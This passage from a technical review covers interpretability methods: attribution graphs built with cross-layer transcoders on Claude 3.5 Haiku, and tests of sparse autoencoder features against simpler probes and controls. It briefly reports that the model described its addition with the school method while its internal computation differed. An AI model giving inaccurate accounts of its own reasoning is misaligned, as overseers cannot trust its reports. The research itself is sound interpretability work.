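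An SAE would not be enough for this. It reconstructs a hidden state but doesn't show how the network computed it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to predict each MLP's output. Its features read the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_l = JumpReLU( W_l x_l ) and ŷ_l = the sum of D_kl a_k over all layers k up to l

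Here x_l is the hidden state at layer l, and a_l contains the activations of that layer's features. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. ŷ_l is the predicted output of the MLP at layer l, and the matrix D_kl determines how the features of layer k contribute to it. Training reduces the prediction error and keeps most activations at zero.

For an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token. The resulting replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.

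The replacement model differs from the original half the time, which makes it a poor basis for an explanation, so the method corrects it separately for every prompt. The method adds back whatever the transcoder failed to predict, as error terms with no interpretation. It also copies the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

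### Tracing influence through the features

With the attention patterns fixed, a feature's input is just a sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" receives input from three others, with invented numbers:

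| Earlier feature | Activation | Connection | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Say a capital | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Say a country | 1 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Total | | | 2.5 |

The attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between features, ending at the token the model produced. To measure influence over several steps, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs and scale each feature's inputs to add up to 1. They then multiply the shares along each path and add the products. If "Dallas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "Texas", "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "say Austin", and "Dallas" also supplies 0.1 of the input to "say Austin" directly, the total influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4.

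Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program removes the features and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram.

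The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested whether it also holds for the original. They removed features from the original model and measured the effect on later ones. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for effects across a few layers than across many.

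### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, using 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly answered "Austin". It could have reached this answer by first identifying the state as Texas, or just by using a learned association between Dallas and Austin.

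The graph contained two routes to "Austin". On one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital. The other led more directly from Dallas.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the first route in the original model. They suppressed groups of features by setting each feature to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

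In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the answer must have depended on the internal features for the state.

These changes are stronger than ordinary ablation, so they may produce even less natural hidden states. Ameisen and colleagues also usually try a change over several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. The tests show that the features can control the answer, but may exaggerate how much the answer normally depends on them.

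### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The rhyming poems in the same study show how one choice can affect many later tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The graph traced the rhyme back to the line break, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the features responsible for the rhyme to appear near the end of that line.

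Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break changed the words in the middle of the line as well as the last one. Changing the same features at any other token did not affect the ending. In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time.

The graph for one token can therefore show a decision that shaped a whole line. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed them in the others, or the model may not always choose the rhyme in advance. A couplet also has an obvious token to start from, whereas it is harder to tell which token contains the decision in a long answer recommending a medical treatment.

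A model's explanation of its own decisions can be wrong, although asking for one is much simpler than tracing the computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the 1. The attribution graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model's explanation probably reflects how people describe addition in its training text.

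### Where attribution graphs fall short

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in those the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did.

One of the method's largest gaps is that it takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where the correct answer was "(B) 1945". The graph attributed the answer to features active on the tokens after "(B)", but it did not show why the model selected that option over the others, because the selection happened through attention.

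This matters for text classification because prompts are often multiple-choice questions. Le Bail and colleagues, for instance, gave their left-to-right models a numbered list of news topics after each article, and the models answered with a number. A graph might trace such an answer to the chosen option without showing how the article led the model to choose it.

The error terms can also hide the important part of the model's computation. In one example, the model refused a request for password-stealing software that was disguised with irregular spelling and capital letters. Nearly everything in the graph for the disguised words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had led to the refusal. People often most want explanations for unusual prompts like this one, which are probably the hardest for the transcoder.

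Graphs normally show only active features, but a decision can depend on a feature that stayed inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answered a question it should have declined requires knowing why the features for being unable to answer were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about well-known and invented people, a method that requires some idea of what to look for.

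Features can also be narrower than the factors that people want to know about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and found no feature active for all twelve. Researchers can group such features by hand, but the explanation then depends partly on how they group them. The descriptions of features can also be wrong. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check every feature on all sums of numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled some features when relying on passages of text.

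Researchers outside Anthropic can compute attribution graphs only for models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announces free software for this, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The results on Claude 3.5 Haiku don't establish how well attribution graphs would explain the strongest models of 2026, which are far more capable.

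## Comparing extracted features with simpler methods

A feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can add nothing to what a simpler method would have found, even if it looks convincing. A "hostile review" feature is less impressive if a plain linear classifier detects hostile reviews better. A clear description of a feature also proves little if random directions get equally clear descriptions. Researchers have run many of these comparisons, and SAEs have often done badly. However, most of the tests measure how well features predict something about a text, and a feature that predicts poorly can still be part of how a language model reaches its decisions.

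### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes work better on SAE features than on the model's hidden state. If the features correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading data. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and took the last token's hidden state from Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The researchers compared them with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers on the hidden state itself.

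The measure was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive text above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task using validation data, as an engineer would, and then measured its performance on test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options, because trying many SAE probes and reporting only the best would overstate their performance. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result was slightly worse than without SAE probes.

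They had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions:

| Condition | What varied | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain from SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels corrupted | No meaningful average gain over logistic regression |
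| Changed texts | Eight tasks with a new language, altered names or harder examples | Logistic regression often did better |

One of the failures with changed texts can be traced to a feature for the phrase "living room". Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it was not active on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad. Removing irrelevant features from the probes raised the AUC by only 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another.

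### Whole texts against last tokens

An earlier study at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only activations at the last token. The Anthropic study's baseline also used the highest value of each raw coordinate, which works poorly because single coordinates have no meaning of their own.

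Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a stronger baseline that also reads every token. With x_t as the hidden state of token t, it computes

score = Σ_t w_t (x_t · v), where w_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

Training sets both vectors. The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v measures the property. Suppose a text has three tokens, with x_t · q equal to 0, 3 and 0, and x_t · v equal to −1, 4 and −1. The middle token gets 91% of the weight, and the score is about 3.5. A plain average of the x_t · v values would give 0.67, and the last token alone would give −1.

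On 60 of the datasets, SAE probes that used the whole text beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. When the baselines also used the whole text, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers describe this as a recurring pattern. They were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", and the improvements disappeared when they looked for a strong baseline.

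The same difference probably explains much of the more favourable result in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They used SAE features to detect toxic text, harmful prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They added up each feature's activations over all tokens, converted totals above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and trained a logistic regression on all the features. The F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was above 0.8. Features from middle layers usually did best, and those from the 9-billion-parameter models did better than those from the smaller one.

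These classifiers often beat both weighted word counts and a probe on the last token's hidden state. The comparison with word counts is fair because both methods use the whole text, but the comparison with the probe is unfair because the probe uses only one token's hidden state, as Kantamneni and colleagues themselves acknowledge. They also tried converting feature values to 0 or 1 and found no significant benefit.

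Gallifant and colleagues' result shows that SAE features retain a lot of useful information. But their classifiers could use 16,000 to 131,000 features at once, far too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognise when a user asks a chat model for something harmful. They made the task harder by including jailbreaks and harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking for its word count. The final test used different datasets and jailbreaks from those in training.

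A linear probe on the hidden state had an AUC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. Probes on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could fit it, but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the hidden states. For the original SAE, this lowered the AUC by only 0.002 on ordinary test prompts but by 0.048 on new kinds of prompts. The SAE had lost information that mattered mainly for the new kinds, so tests on familiar texts can fail to reveal the loss.

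Smith and colleagues don't know why the SAE probes did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have missed some of the directions needed to detect it. The SAE may also represent misleading clues as well as it represents genuine ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few features wouldn't favor the genuine ones. The researchers decided to give SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it, though they still consider SAEs useful for some purposes.

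### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from descriptions of SAE features, so the SAE should have had a matching feature for each one. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the texts, including difficult negative examples that used a related word in a different sense.

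One of the simplest competitors, difference in means, uses the direction

w = (average hidden state of texts with the concept) − (average hidden state of texts without it)

The method detects the concept by taking the dot product of the vector w with a hidden state, and steers the model by adding a multiple of w to its hidden states as it generates text. A language model then rates the text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which are how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 gives an overall score of 0.

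| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The SAE rows show that much of the detection problem came from the feature descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to choose the feature, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE usually had a suitable feature, but the automated descriptions were poor or led to the wrong one. Kantamneni and colleagues report a feature that identified Italian items with an AUC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Even the features that Wu and colleagues chose with labelled texts only matched word counts, although texts that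 a language model writes to order may contain unusually obvious words, which would help word counts.

The linear probe is more relevant to explanation. It was among the best methods at detecting concepts, but its directions steered the model worse than the SAE's, so a direction that indicates a factor very well may not be the one that changes the model's output.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the steering result. They matched SAE features to the tags people put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" in the sports forum. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens that activated it and tested how well this share predicted the tag. They then kept the 50 best matches that also passed a test of the feature's effect on the output, and chose a steering strength for each.

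For several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that had scored about 0.6 in the *AxBench* tests on a model of the same size, but prompting did better. Choosing features only by when they were active, without testing their effect on the output, made little difference, so features chosen this way often influenced the output too. But these features were the best matches from SAEs with 131,000 features, so the result is weak evidence about a typical feature.

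### Changing a country but not a language

Explaining a decision often requires changing one factor while leaving the others alone. In 2024, Huang and colleagues introduced RAVEL, which tests this using facts about things such as cities. To change which country a model assigns to Paris, the SAE method encodes the model's hidden states for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with an SAE. It learns from examples which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris, then puts the decoded result back into the model. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

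The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. If an edit changes the country 80% of the time and preserves the other facts 60% of the time, it scores 0.7. An edit that did nothing would score 0.5, the average of 0% and 100%.

In an early test, the SAE features of GPT-2 separated geographic facts less well than its individual neurons did (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024, cited by Kantamneni and colleagues). *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAVEL score of 0.72 for an SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, but only 0.51 for one on a later layer. In the same study, some SAEs with partly random weights scored as well as fully trained ones.

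### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data with known factors. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each example. The SAEs were set to the right number of features and the right number active at once, which favored them.

When all the factors were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 true directions; one found only three. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some factors were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. The impossibility theorem already implied that fitting the data well does not identify its factors without further assumptions. In this experiment, most of the SAEs failed to identify the factors even though the sparsity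 assumption was correct.

For real hidden states nobody knows the true factors, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three restricted versions. In one, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values. Another fixed the encoder's weights at random. The third let the decoder's directions move, but only while they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These are the results for one common type of SAE:

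| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy of one-feature probes | RAVEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated descriptions also predicted feature activity almost as well for the SAE that stayed near its random start (a score of 0.88) as for the fully trained SAE (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores cannot establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. With more than 73,000 features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

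The comparison is less damaging to SAEs than it first appears, because a cosine limit of 0.8 still lets training move a feature a long way towards a real factor. Suppose r is a random starting direction and f is a true factor almost at right angles to it, as nearly any two directions are in 2,304 dimensions. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f has a cosine of about 0.8 with r, which is around the limit, and about 0.6 with f. The versions with fully fixed parts are stricter controls, and they did clearly worse at explaining variance and on RAVEL. Across all the layers, models and types of SAE, the fully trained versions were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues present the study as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

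Another control keeps the SAE but randomises the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automated descriptions of the features scored about as well as those for trained transformers. This makes sense because even a random network gives the word "freezer" the same starting vector each time. An SAE can therefore find a "freezer" feature that reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned.

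### Features that change or disappear

SAE training starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same hidden states can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When two SAEs with 131,000 features each were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both. They conclude that an SAE divides the hidden states in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

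Two engineers could therefore explain the same decision with different lists of factors, and both lists could be true. If removing a feature changes the model's label, that effect is real whether or not another SAE would have found the feature. But if a factor is missing from one SAE's list, that is weak evidence that the model ignores it.

An SAE feature for a factor can also fail to activate on some inputs where the factor is present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) called this feature absorption and studied it in features for the first letter of a word. For example, a feature may be active on most words starting with S but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" already includes the information about its first letter.

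Sparsity encourages this for the same reason that it merges scariness and gore when they always occur together. A single "short" feature that includes the letter S needs less total activation than separate "short" and S features, so the SAE leaves the S feature off for that word. The S feature still works for most other words, and a list of its strongest activations would not reveal the failure.

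The same could happen with films. If reviews of one famous horror film have their own feature, a general "scary" feature might be inactive on them. A reader would wrongly conclude that scariness did not affect the classification, and removing the "scary" feature would seem to confirm this.

Matryoshka SAEs try to prevent absorption by training several nested sets of features at once. The smallest set has to reconstruct the hidden state on its own, so its general features can't leave exceptions to more specific ones. Smith and colleagues consider this substantial progress on absorption, but it doesn't address the other criticisms. Matryoshka SAEs were among the three types that recovered only 7% to 9% of the artificial factors in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. TopK SAEs did best in that test, but on real hidden states their partly random versions again came close to the trained one.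 Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no significant improvement in probing.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests evaluate them on the wrong task. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance, whereas an SAE can suggest concepts nobody had considered. In an online discussion of the DeepMind report, one of its researchers agreed that most good applications of SAEs so far are in discovery and generating hypotheses.

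In the report, for example, one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation rather than harm. The team corrected this before training the final probes, so the SAE also improved the linear probe, which outperformed it.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They also found an SAE feature for ungrammatical sentences that exposed wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. An ordinary logistic regression also led to both discoveries. For the AI texts, they ran the regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE was more convenient because its features already had descriptions.

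HypotheSAEs is better evidence for the discovery argument. Movva, Peng and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). It trains an SAE on text embeddings and selects the features that best predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines gets more clicks. A language model describes each selected feature, and the description becomes a hypothesis to test on new texts. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the methods it was compared with, and it used much less computation. The comparison of document collections by Jiang and colleagues also supports the discovery argument, and it cost less than asking a language model directly.

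Both methods explain patterns in texts, not the decisions of a particular model. Using a classifier's labels as the outcome in HypotheSAEs would produce good candidates for what the classifier responds to, but these would still be correlations until someone tested them on the classifier.

### Which failures matter for an explanation

In the same online discussion, Marks, whose experiment removed gender from a profession classifier, objected to judging SAEs by sparse probes. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. Whether an SAE has found the model's concepts is a separate question from whether classifiers work better with a few sensible concepts.

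Another participant added that the model's concept may differ slightly from the one in the dataset. For example, a model might use a concept that matches people's idea of harmful intent 98% of the time. A feature that captured the model's concept exactly would score lower on the human labels than a linear probe trained on them, but it would better explain why the model refused a request. This participant suggested that a much more relevant test would be to use features to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

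The probing results are therefore mainly about prediction. They are a good reason not to build a harmful-prompt detector with an SAE, but they don't show that the model doesn't use the SAE's features. Poor steering is also weak evidence against an explanation, since a factor may affect one decision without controlling a whole answer. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model.

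Misleading descriptions, absorption and lost information are more serious for an explanation, because they can make it name the wrong factor, omit one that matters or leave out part of the computation. A low RAVEL score also matters, because if changing a feature for one fact also changes other facts, an ablation can't show which fact affected the decision. The results with random weights show only that a feature's clear description is not evidence that the model learned or uses the feature. They don't invalidate evidence from an ablation.

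The gender experiment shows why these questions need separate answers. According to Marks, deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. This makes the SAE less impressive as a tool, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought. But it doesn't overturn the finding that the classifier relied on gender and, if anything, supports it with a simpler method.

Ablations need a stricter control than removing random directions, and Liu and Deng provide a good example. They paired each feature that promoted a coherent group of words with one that did not. Both features came from the same layer, were active at the same token and had a similar size. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the test, removing the word-promoting feature changed the associated word's score more than removing its match. A large difference was likely because they had selected these features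 for their direct connection to particular words, but the same design would work for a classifier's label.

### A checklist of controls

1. Compare the features with logistic regression, difference in means and word counts, and give every method the same tokens and labelled examples.
2. Test each description on near misses, other languages and unfamiliar kinds of text.
3. Repeat the evaluation with random directions and with a randomly initialised copy of the language model.
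4. Train a second SAE from a different random start and check whether the important features return.
5. Check that the model gives the same labels when it works from the SAE's reconstruction, especially on unusual texts.
6. Look for texts that clearly show the factor but do not activate its feature.
7. Remove the feature and, separately, a matched control feature, then compare how often the label changes.
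8. Edit the factor in the text itself and check that the label changes as the explanation predicts.
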